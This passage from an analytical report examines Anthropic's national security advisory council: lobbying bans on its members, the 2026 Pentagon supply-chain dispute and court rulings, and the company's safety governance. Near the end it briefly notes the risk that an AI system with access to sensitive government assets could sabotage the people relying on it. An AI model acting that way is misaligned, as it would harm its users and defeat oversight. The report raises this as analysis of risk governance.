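Roy Blunt left the Senate on 3 January 2023, and his two-year ban ended on 3 January 2025. When Anthropic announced the council almost eight months later, he could legally ask any senator to support the company's position.

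Jon Tester left the Senate on 3 January 2025, so his ban runs until 3 January 2027. For the council's first sixteen months, he may not ask a former colleague on the defense spending subcommittee to do something for Anthropic. This weakens the access view considerably, because he can't use his most recent contacts. But a former senator's ban covers only Congress, so Section 207 doesn't stop him from calling the Pentagon. He may also tell Anthropic's lobbyists which senators to approach.

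Dave Luber is the most complicated case because the National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the Pentagon. The Record's *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month’s end* gave his retirement date as 30 May 2025, three months before the council's launch. His rank almost certainly made him a senior official under section 207, which would have barred him from contacting the NSA on Anthropic's behalf for one year, until 30 May 2026. The ethics regulations treat the NSA as separate from the rest of the Pentagon for this purpose, so the ban would not have covered other defense offices.

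Section 1045 has no such separation and would cover the whole department. How long it applied to Luber depends on his civil service tier, which is not publicly known. His ban ended on 30 May 2026 if he was in the lower two tiers of the defense intelligence executive service, but lasts until 30 May 2027 if he was higher. The Pentagon exempts a different category of senior intelligence staff, but Luber was probably an executive because he headed a large NSA directorate. The dates could be slightly later because the Pentagon counts from the end of any final leave.

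Until 30 May 2027, Luber also may not represent Anthropic to the government on specific matters that were under his authority in his last year, and the ban is permanent for matters he worked on himself. From the day he joined, he could have advised Anthropic's engineers on defending a network. But in the council's first nine months, section 1045 would probably have stopped him from lobbying a Pentagon appointee to buy Claude or helping to prepare a White House meeting about Anthropic's Pentagon contract.

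### Who has to register as a lobbyist

After a cooling-off period ends, a former official may lobby openly. The Lobbying Disclosure Act then determines whether that lobbying must be disclosed. A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if the client pays them, they make more than one lobbying contact, and lobbying takes up at least 20% of the time they spend on that client over three months. Payment need not be in cash, so shares would count. Time spent preparing for contacts counts toward the 20%.

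An outside lobbyist also does not have to register for a client that pays $3,500 or less for lobbying in a quarter. A company with its own lobbyists does not have to register if it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in a quarter, but Anthropic spends far more.

An adviser who does little work for a company can meet the 20% test with very little lobbying. A paid council member who gave Anthropic ten hours in a quarter would reach 20% with two hours of lobbying, including preparation. A member who gave forty hours could spend more than seven on lobbying without reaching it, so members who give more advice can also lobby more without registering. An unpaid member would never have to register, which is one reason it matters that Anthropic hasn't said how it pays the council.

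The tests for lobbyist registration are separate from the bans in section 207. A former official can violate the bans with one prohibited call, even if they do no other lobbying and would never have to register.

### The two China commissioners

Kuiken and Hodges still hold public posts, so they also need conflict-of-interest rules. Both advise Congress as members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Kuiken is its vice chair for the 2026 report and will serve until the end of 2027, while Hodges' term ends on 31 December 2026. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2026) listed ten members at an April hearing on China's data strategy, so Anthropic's two advisers made up a fifth of it.

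Few known rules would require either man to recuse himself. The main federal conflict-of-interest law, section 208 of title 18, stops executive branch officials from working on matters that affect their own finances. It probably doesn't apply here, because the commission belongs to the legislative branch, as it stated in *Josh Hodges, Chris Slevin Appointed to U.S.-China Commission* (2025). The bribery laws do apply, but advising a company is not bribery. The commission's founding law, *22 U.S.C. § 7002*, requires expertise and a security clearance and applies House travel rules to members' trips, but it has no clause on conflicts of interest or recusal.

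Congress has written such rules for a similar body, the US Commission on International Religious Freedom. *Standards of conduct and disclosure*, from the law on that commission, sets limits on its payments to people and groups affiliated with its members. A similar rule for the China commission would not settle whether a commissioner who advises an AI company should vote on chip exports. The China commission may have internal ethics rules that settle this, but none is publicly known.

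Neither man is known to have disclosed a recusal. Kuiken does disclose his connection to the council in his official biography on the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Commission Members* page. The biography also lists his firm, Silver Valley Strategies, which advises executives and investors on government strategy. Hodges' biography on the same page mentions VEON but not Anthropic. He may have left the council, or the commission may have reused the text from his appointment in May 2025, three months before the council existed.

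An earlier commissioner, Jacob Helberg, had a similar conflict. While serving, he was also a policy adviser to Palantir's chief executive and campaigned for a law to ban TikTok or force its sale. In *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024), experts told The Intercept that they saw no legal bar to his membership, although one of them, Bill Hartung, called it a clear conflict of interest. Scott Amey of the Project On Government Oversight wanted Helberg to make clear whether he was speaking for Palantir or as an adviser to Congress. Helberg's official biography began with his Palantir job, but nobody mentioned the company at a hearing that February. Kuiken's biography similarly mentions Anthropic, but not what he does when a recommendation would affect the company.

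### What the public can find out

The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers groups that Congress, the president or an agency sets up or uses to get advice for the government. It requires many of them to announce their meetings, open them to the public and release their papers. Anthropic set up its council to get advice for itself, so the act does not apply, even when members discuss government business. The Supreme Court read the act narrowly in 1989, when it ruled that the act did not cover an American Bar Association committee that gave the Justice Department its views on possible judges.

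The act covers the China commission because Congress amended the U.S. Code in 2005 to make it apply. So the public can usually watch Kuiken and Hodges discuss China at a commission hearing, but has no right to know what they tell Anthropic about it.

Lobbying reports provide a little more information, but they don't list individual meetings or who attended them. No council members appear on Anthropic's list of in-house lobbyists. This would be true if the council never contacted the government, but also if unpaid members called officials often or paid members stayed below the 20% threshold.

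Former officials don't have to file public reports showing that they obeyed their bans. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Representation Relating to Compensation of Former DOD Officials* (2022) requires some companies bidding for Pentagon contracts to tell the Pentagon, but not the public, that to the best of their knowledge the former defense officials they pay to work on the contract are following the rules. Agreements like Anthropic's $200 million prototype deal are generally exempt from these purchasing regulations.

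Securities rules generally require a listed company such as Anthropic to publish what it pays directors and top executives, but not what it pays outside advisers. Anthropic could voluntarily publish the council's pay and say whether it allows members to contact officials on its behalf.

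## Whether the council protected Anthropic in its 2026 conflict with the government

If the council gave Anthropic useful political access, the company needed it in 2026. Between February and June, the president, the defense secretary and the Commerce Department all acted against Anthropic, and by then the law allowed most council members to contact at least some of the officials involved. These events are only a rough test of whether the council provided useful access, because nobody knows how the government would have treated Anthropic without the council.

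### From a contract demand to a ban

The conflict began with fall 2025 talks about GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon wanted a clause that would let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. From December, Dario Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which later reviewed the emails, found that the private talks had stayed respectful. Amodei explained that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

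On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have contradicted his written order, so a friendly call to a lower-ranking official could not have achieved much.

Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, on 24 February. By Heck's undisputed account, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security and that restricts its use in government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force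 Anthropic to supply Claude without the two bans. The threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the company as both a danger and essential.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. *Pentagon assault on Anthropic sends shockwaves across Silicon Valley*, a Washington Post report carried by the Inquirer, cites a person familiar with the talks who said that Michael was on the phone with Anthropic at that moment, suggesting that it allow the analysis of some bulk data on Americans.

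Late that evening, OpenAI announced its own deal to put its models on classified networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said the agreement banned domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force. Jeremy Lewin, a State Department official, said the deal gave the Pentagon the "all lawful use" it wanted, and that Anthropic had rejected the same compromise.

Agencies began dropping Claude within hours. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which had helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier, told its teams to pause work that used the company's AI and sent Anthropic stop-work orders. Two of the agency's former heads, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty and Jill Hruby, were founding members of the council.

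Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. Anthropic received notice on 4 March, and that morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft, saying "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws against it. Section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national security systems, and Anthropic challenged its designation under that law in the federal trial court in San Francisco. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 gives similar powers but sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Duffy explains in *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that Congress wrote both laws with foreign threats in mind. The government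 had never before publicly designated a company under section 3252, and its only public use of the 2018 act had been against a Swiss cybersecurity firm with Russian ties.

### The government's case

Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memo dated 2 March, after Hegseth had announced the decision. Outsiders can't fully inspect an AI model, and the supplier trains each new version, so the military has to trust the supplier not to build in something harmful. Michael argued that Anthropic had lost that trust. He wrote that it had asked for an approval role in military operations. He later explained that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the bans.

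He also objected to Anthropic's public criticism during the talks, and to an executive asking a contractor how Claude was used in an operation. The operation was probably the US seizure of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, since The Inquirer reports that Anthropic asked Palantir about Claude's role in it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The concern about real-time approval is reasonable, because a commander can't depend on reaching Anthropic by phone during an attack. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) made the broader argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's agenda. Thayer accepted that Anthropic may criticize the government and decline its business, but thought that a supplier creates too much uncertainty for the military if it keeps control over lawful uses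 of an essential system.

The obvious remedy was for the government to buy from another company, and Anthropic had offered to help it switch. The government replied that Anthropic could still get into its systems as a subcontractor. That is a good reason to keep Claude out of certain contracts, but it doesn't explain why Trump's order covered agencies with no national security role, or why a company that sells food to the army should have to stop using Claude to answer its email. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with Anthropic.

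### Opposite rulings in two courts

Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's ban on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public statements. She relied partly on Trump's and Hegseth's language and partly on timing. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two usage bans for about two years, had given the company a Top Secret clearance during that time, and had recorded no supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

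Lin also found that the designation did not fit section 3252, which covers the risk that an adversary will secretly sabotage a system, whereas Anthropic had openly insisted on contract terms. By then the government had stopped arguing that the company could disable Claude during an operation. Neither side disputed that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it, or that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model first. The government's remaining argument was that a future version might contain something harmful, but Lin thought that risk applied equally to other suppliers' AI.

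The Pentagon had also broken its own procedures. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but Michael assessed it himself while he was negotiating with the company. Hegseth did not discuss milder measures in his notices to Congress, although the law required him to. Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

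The D.C. Circuit was much more deferential. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against court management of military AI purchases during a war, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government argued that judges should defer most to predictions about national security, according to Law & Crime. At the hearing in May, two judges appointed by Trump seemed to agree. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Gregory Katsas worried the model was unpredictable and Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

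Katsas and Rao ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes their finding that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk the act covers. They held that Hegseth was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had not exceeded his powers under the act or the Constitution. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply-chain risk.

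The two courts were applying different laws, which explains some of the difference, but they also disagreed about how much a judge should ask of an official who says he doesn't trust a supplier. Lin saw distrust based mainly on a company's public criticism as retaliation. The appeals judges thought the technology's opacity made distrust a legitimate reason to act. Lin had the stronger case on motive, because the Pentagon was close to signing a contract with the company it had just called a threat. The majority's point about opacity would be more convincing if the Pentagon had treated other suppliers' models the same way.

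On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Anthropic (2026) had told the court in April that it received Hegseth's written determination on 19 March, more than two weeks after he signed it. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

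No decision on the request is known as of early December 2026. Until the full court acts, Anthropic remains excluded from Pentagon contracts, while Lin's ruling protects its right to compete for work at other agencies. The Pentagon's ban is narrower than the one Hegseth first announced. MeriTalk says it stops contractors from using Anthropic's models on defense contracts. The law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that the Justice Department said in the San Francisco case that contractors could still use Claude for other work.

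### The export-control order and the prospectus

The conflict spread well beyond one Pentagon contract on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Their 19-day absence was a serious loss for a company that earns most of its money outside government. No known account credits a council member with getting the models back.

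In October, Anthropic still warned investors in its prospectus that its positions on AI safety and regulation could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company thought officials might investigate it, apply rules to it selectively, or treat it worse than others in contracts and staff visas. Anthropic listed the Pentagon case, a possible return of export controls and a Federal Trade Commission inquiry among its open disputes with Washington. It also said it expected to keep speaking out on AI policy and supporting political groups.

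A prospectus tends to overstate a company's worries because investors can sue over a risk it left out. By Nolan's count, Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its roughly 300-page filing to threats to its business. But the warnings about politics describe events that had already happened. The filing came fourteen months after Anthropic announced its bipartisan council, and it did not describe the company's relations with the government as secure.

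### Looking for the council's members

The best account of the talks is Lin's 59-page ruling, which draws on emails, sworn statements and the Pentagon's file. It identifies Amodei and Heck as Anthropic's representatives. None of the council's eleven founding members is mentioned in the ruling, the Washington Post report or Duffy's article. The Post quotes Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. He is not the council's Patrick Shanahan, who established the center.

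On 5 March, 35 people from national security, business and civil society wrote to the leaders of the House and Senate armed services committees to object to the designation. FAI's *Defense and AI Leaders on Pentagon’s Attack on Anthropic* (2026) lists them all. The signatories include former CIA director Michael Hayden, three former secretaries of the Navy or Air Force, and several retired admirals and generals, but no council members.

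This absence is weaker evidence than it seems. The letter was more persuasive coming from people without ties to Anthropic, so the organizers may not have asked council members to sign, or Anthropic may have preferred that they not sign. Some members also had reasons to stay out. Jon Tester could not lawfully lobby Congress for Anthropic until January 2027 and may not have wanted to risk his own opinion being taken as lobbying for the company. Duffy, who signed the letter, criticized large defense contractors for saying almost nothing in public. Patrick Shanahan, a council member who sits on the board of the contractor Leidos, would have had the same reason for caution as those companies.

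Former officials also supported Anthropic in court. Clearinghouse lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic in the appeal in April, and one, by Thayer, supporting the government. One of the briefs for Anthropic came from former service secretaries, the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force. None of the eleven council members has held such a post. Another came from Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, together with the Institute for Security and Technology. A third came from a group listed on the docket as former senior national security officials. Several council members would fit that description, but the docket doesn't name the individuals, so it is unclear whether any council members were in the group.

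The same uncertainty applies to the October briefs supporting a rehearing. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* names Panetta, who isn't on the council, but describes the other former officials only as a group. Even a full list of names wouldn't show private advice or conversations with old colleagues, which would be expected to make up most of an advisory council's work.

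### Why the council did not prevent the conflict

The public record does settle one version of the access view, that the members' names alone would improve Anthropic's standing with Republicans, because that benefit didn't depend on anything the members did in private. Exactly six months after Anthropic announced the council, Trump called the company "radical left" and its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". If the council's Republicans were meant to protect Anthropic from that charge, they failed to do so with Trump, whose opinion mattered most.

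Anthropic could also reach the right officials and be heard by them, which on the access view is what a company wants from well-connected advisers. Amodei met Hegseth in person, and Michael was still negotiating when the ban came. Anthropic still lost, because it would not make the concession the officials wanted.

It is unclear whether council members tried to help. If they used their contacts and failed, one would expect to find meetings, calls or letters that had no effect, but none is known. The outcome is equally consistent with a failed attempt and with no attempt at all.

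Members might instead have softened the outcome unnoticed. If so, some of the government's later concessions should be hard to explain any other way. One was that Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act. In April, senior White House officials also talked with Amodei about working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, and press reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The Commerce Department also let the two withdrawn models return after less than three weeks.

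Most of these events have a more ordinary explanation. Agencies had good reason to want Mythos, and Anthropic had briefed officials on it before the release. The Justice Department narrowed Hegseth's ban because it couldn't defend the original in court. Dave Luber, a former head of cybersecurity at the National Security Agency, is the council member best placed to have helped there, but in April he was almost certainly still barred from contacting the agency on Anthropic's behalf. The return of the two models is harder to assess because little is public about how Anthropic and the department settled it.

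Events in Congress offer slightly better evidence that council members helped quietly. Duffy reports that four senators, the leaders of the Armed Services Committee and the top defense appropriators from both parties, sent a letter urging Anthropic and the Pentagon to keep talking. Tester had been a top defense appropriator himself, and Roy Blunt, who faced no legal bar, knew the Senate well. By late July, a defense bill also contained language to stop the government from designating an American company a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026). Either man might have contributed to these efforts, but so might Anthropic's registered lobbyists, who reported working on supply-chain risk, and the senators could have acted unprompted. The letter arrived shortly before the talks ended and did not stop the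 ban, and the bill is not known to have become law.

Congress would also have been friendlier if the members had the wrong connections for this administration. Trump, Hegseth and Michael made the decisions. Most of the members with recent agency experience had served under Biden, and that may have hurt Anthropic more than it helped.

How much Anthropic's poor relations with the administration mattered depends on what OpenAI agreed to. If Altman is right that the Pentagon accepted the same two principles from OpenAI, the terms alone can't explain why Anthropic fared so much worse, and those relations probably made the difference. If Lewin is right that OpenAI accepted all lawful uses, the companies responded differently to the same demand, and better contacts would have helped only if they had persuaded Anthropic to give in or the Pentagon to back down. Duffy's reading of OpenAI's published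 explanation is closer to Lewin's account, since she found that OpenAI could enforce its limits only by ending the contract. Anthropic had hired a firm with former Trump officials by November 2025, three months before the ban, so such connections were not enough to prevent it.

The last possibility is that Anthropic never meant the council for this kind of fight. That would explain why the company's own executives and lawyers handled the dispute in public. The council's written tasks do not include defending Anthropic in a political dispute, but they do include deepening its partnerships with government. The Pentagon agreement, worth up to $200 million, was the largest of these partnerships to be made public, and it would be strange if Anthropic had lost it without asking anyone on the council for advice. Christopher Fonzone, who had spent years telling officials what the law permits, could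 have explained what "all lawful uses" would allow, and Patrick Shanahan could have judged whether Hegseth was bluffing.

The most plausible account combines the last two explanations. The council was poorly suited to influencing the people in charge, and Anthropic probably relied on its members for advice, if it relied on them at all. This is an inference from who was on the council and who negotiated. It would be wrong if, for example, Blunt had spent the last week of February calling senators.

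### Whether the refusal shows that the council had not made Anthropic compliant

People who distrust the council might make nearly the opposite complaint, that having so many former security officials as advisers would lead Anthropic to do whatever the government asked. Anthropic's refusal to sign is strong evidence against the simple form of this claim. It kept its two bans under a direct threat from the defense secretary, when it could expect to lose its Pentagon business and perhaps much more.

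The conflict is weaker evidence against the milder claim that Anthropic had moved closer to the security agencies' way of thinking. The company had already loosened its rules for the Pentagon, and it then gave up most of the remaining ones in the talks. There is no evidence that the council caused any of this, and Anthropic might have made the same concessions without it.

The refusal also does not show that Anthropic overruled its advisers. Both bans were older than the council, and many people with careers similar to its members' supported them. Hayden and the other signatories of the March letter wrote that the two principles had broad public support and were consistent with the Pentagon's published policies. A former deputy director of the CIA or a former head of the Office of Legal Counsel could easily have agreed and told Amodei to hold firm. Others on the council might have thought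 he was throwing away a valuable relationship over uses that the Pentagon said it had no plans for.

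## What say the council has over safety decisions

If the council did advise Amodei in February, he was free to ignore it. No known rule requires Anthropic to consult the members, follow their advice or explain decisions that go against it. Many useful advisers work on these terms, but this means the council's influence on safety depends on how much the company's leaders want its advice. They will probably want it least when safety would require large sacrifices.

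### Five questions to ask of an advisory body

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) examines how an AI company could set up a body to promote its own ethical behavior and so reduce risks to the public. It divides the design into five questions: what the body is responsible for, its legal structure, who sits on it, how it makes decisions, and what resources it has. Anthropic never called its council an ethics board, so a poor result on these questions would not be a broken promise, but they are still a good guide to how much the council could do for safety.

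The researchers list six jobs for such a body, including overseeing the release of models, helping to assess risks and hearing from whistleblowers. Anthropic's description of the council mentions none of these. The closest match is advising on strategic partnerships, and the researchers' examples of those include Google's work for the Pentagon on Project Maven. But the researchers wanted a body that could argue against a risky partnership, while Anthropic asked its council to help deepen partnerships. A warning would also have more influence if it went directly to the board of directors, but Anthropic has not said whom the council reports to.

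A company can staff such a body with its own employees, who can get information easily, but management can then disband it at will. It can instead contract with a separate legal entity, which is more independent and can hold the company to an agreement. The council seems to have the weaknesses of both legal structures. Its members are outsiders, so they don't pick up information through daily work at Anthropic, and no known separate entity or contract stops Anthropic from closing the council.

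The council does best on membership. Schuett and colleagues think seniority is particularly important for bodies that can only advise, because executives take senior people more seriously. They also expect most boards to benefit from technical, ethical and legal expertise. The council has a very experienced government lawyer in Christopher Fonzone, but no AI researcher. The researchers would probably also worry about who picks new members, since a body that chooses its own members is more independent. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it looked forward to naming additional members, which suggests the company meant to choose them.

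The council's lack of binding powers is normal. In 2023 the researchers knew of only one ethics board that could bind its company, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overrule content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Members of other boards have to rely on persuasion or publicity. In 2022 Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, announced a plan to put Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board. Nine of the board's eleven members resigned publicly, and Axon paused the project amid the outcry.

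Axon's board had published annual reports, so outsiders knew what it was supposed to review and could see that the company had bypassed it. Anthropic's council also has eleven members, and if a former senator resigned from it in protest, the press would certainly report it. But the council has no published procedures, so it would be much harder to show that Anthropic had bypassed it.

If only the company can call a meeting, council members may be unable to respond to an emergency. Hegseth gave Anthropic three days in February, and it is not publicly known whether members could have called a meeting themselves in that time.

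The council's resources are the hardest part to judge because Anthropic has disclosed no budget or staff for it. Meta's board had $20 million a year, and Meta paid the money into a trust several years in advance, which made it harder to use as leverage. Axon paid its members $5,000 a year plus $5,000 per meeting attended. An outside body also has to rely on public information and whatever the company shares, which may be selective. A council member who wanted to know how often Claude makes mistakes in an intelligence agency would presumably have to ask Anthropic or the agency.

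### What the trust can do, and who can overrule it

Unlike the council, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to choose most of Anthropic's board. This power comes from a special class of stock, Class T, which according to Anthropic has no economic rights and no vote on general stockholder matters. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) how its power was to grow from one of five directors to three. In a notice from Anthropic, the trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, credited the trust with appointing the technology executives Jay Kreps and Reed Hastings to the board.

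The trust has indirect influence over safety. It can't order Anthropic to delay a model, but its trustees can replace most of the directors, who can replace the chief executive. When it introduced the trust in 2023, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. They were to focus on extreme events, for example by making sure leaders had an incentive to test future models carefully for catastrophic risks instead of rushing to market.

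Under the 2023 terms, Morley and colleagues explain, the trustees may also request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, and they get advance notice of certain major actions by the board. Anthropic may refuse some requests, such as those that would reveal confidential customer information. Because a government agency's use of Claude is highly confidential, this exception could make it hard for a trustee to check the uses that the council was set up to advise on.

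In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) gave the trust further powers over its risk reports, which set out the dangers of its models and the case for continuing to develop and release them. The trust can now demand an outside review of a report and approves the reviewers, and Anthropic must brief it regularly. The council has no known equivalent rights over safety information.

The founders and employees limit the trust's power. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the share offering created five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. The co-founders' special share, Class F, carries 50.1% of votes, but they can use it to elect only the directors whom the trust does not choose.

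However, the 2023 terms let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus by a newsletter writer who covers AI, concludes that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. The founders alone would not have enough votes for a supermajority, but employees have their own class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters, probably including this one. If the founders and staff both wanted to release a model that the trustees considered dangerous, the trust might delay them but probably could not stop them permanently.

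Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Changes in its membership support the second point. The five original trustees included Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center and specialized in making AI systems do what their developers intend. The four now known to serve are Shah, who ran a global health organization when he joined, Fontaine, the economist Ben Bernanke and the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Stubbs has advised Harvard on AI, but none of the four made a career in AI safety.

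The trust can send a risk report to outside specialists, so the trustees don't have to judge every test themselves. But they do have to recognize when a reassuring report needs further review, and someone like Christiano would be better at that than a former central banker. In *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, Kahn (2026) expected the share sale to put more pressure on Anthropic's unusual governance. Trustees would then need to be confident in their technical judgment, because a delay that investors think is unnecessary will be expensive.

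### Who decides whether to release a model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets out who takes part in decisions to release new models. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those whose main risks it has already analyzed, it must publish a separate analysis of that model.

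Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The company will "usually" also ask trusted outsiders with relevant expertise for comments. The report then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead with the release, and tell the board and the trust afterwards.

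The two executives can't approve the report alone if Anthropic's decision to proceed relies heavily on the argument that AI companies together are creating a high level of risk but its own model adds little to it. The board and the trust must then approve the report too. A veto makes sense here because any company in a race can use the same argument to excuse itself.

Anthropic must also get at least one outside review if a report covers a model that has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this threshold a very high bar. For other reports, the trust can still demand a review, but it may come too late to affect the release. Reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust and then have 30 days to comment, by which time the executives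 will normally have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to complete such reviews earlier in future.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, counted these veto points among the few commitments in the policy that seem to matter. He saw little else that would seriously constrain Anthropic, partly because the company can change the text at any time. Changes need board approval and consultation with the trust, so the trustees would hear about a change but couldn't block it directly.

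The 21-page policy does not mention the council. Anthropic could ask a council member to comment on a report as one of the trusted outsiders, but it could ask anyone else too. The contents list of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has headings for changes to governance and for the review of models before internal use, but none for the council. The body of the report may still mention the council, and a system card, the technical document released with a new model, may thank a member. But Anthropic's main procedure for deciding whether a model is safe to release gives the council no formal role.

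The omission is more surprising for a model that an agency will use than for an ordinary one. The policy covers the danger of an AI system with access to sensitive assets sabotaging the people who rely on it, and Anthropic expects this could eventually apply to systems inside government. Someone would then have to work out what a misbehaving model could access in an agency and how soon staff would notice. Dave Luber, who spent decades defending government networks, could help with that far more than with a general safety test. The Responsible Scaling Officer must already check major contracts against the policy, so Anthropic could easily add a requirement to ask a council member about government contracts.

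On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced in an essay that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, the company's biggest recent decision about releases (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Here too, Anthropic did not have to consult anyone on the council, because the scaling policy lets it pause whenever it thinks it should. There is no known account of whether it consulted them anyway.

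### Richard Fontaine's two roles

Fontaine was already a trustee when Anthropic recruited him for the council. In Anthropic's notice of his appointment to the trust, he called the trust a valuable way to help the company's leaders with "critical decisions".

Fontaine is both a council member and a trustee, which might give the council a route to people with power. For example, if David Cohen told the council that analysts were trusting Claude's summaries too much, Fontaine could raise this with the other trustees. They could ask Anthropic for information or send the next risk report to outside reviewers. If Anthropic ignored them, they could eventually replace directors. None of the other ten council members is known to have a similar way to follow up on advice.

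This is possible, but the council contributes less to it than it seems to. Fontaine has spent his career among national security officials and could call Cohen even if they weren't on the council together. He may also have to keep what he learns as a trustee from the other council members, who then wouldn't know which of their concerns were most relevant. The trust is not known to have credited the council with raising an issue.

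On a less favorable reading, Fontaine's council seat weakens the trust's independence. The trust is supposed to check the company's leaders, while two of the council's three tasks are to help those leaders find government applications and deepen partnerships. If Fontaine helped Anthropic win over an agency and the trust later had to consider whether that agency's use of Claude was safe, he would be judging a project he had worked on, and even honest people can find it hard to see what is wrong with such a project.

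This concern is reasonable but, on the public evidence, fairly small. Fontaine is one of four trustees, and the other trustees, not Anthropic's executives, decide whether to renew his one-year term. Anthropic also refused the Pentagon's terms while he held both posts, although it isn't known what he or the trust advised. The company could address most of the concern by publishing a rule that he steps aside when the trust considers a matter on which he has advised the council. No such rule is known.

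Whether the two roles are compatible also depends on whether and how Anthropic pays Fontaine for his council work. If the work is unpaid, there is no financial conflict. If Anthropic paid him in shares or options, it would clearly break its rule that trustees be "financially disinterested". A cash fee is harder to classify. It fits the rule as written because it would not rise with the company's value. But Fontaine is supposed to help check Anthropic as a trustee, and Anthropic could end the fee by dropping him from the council.

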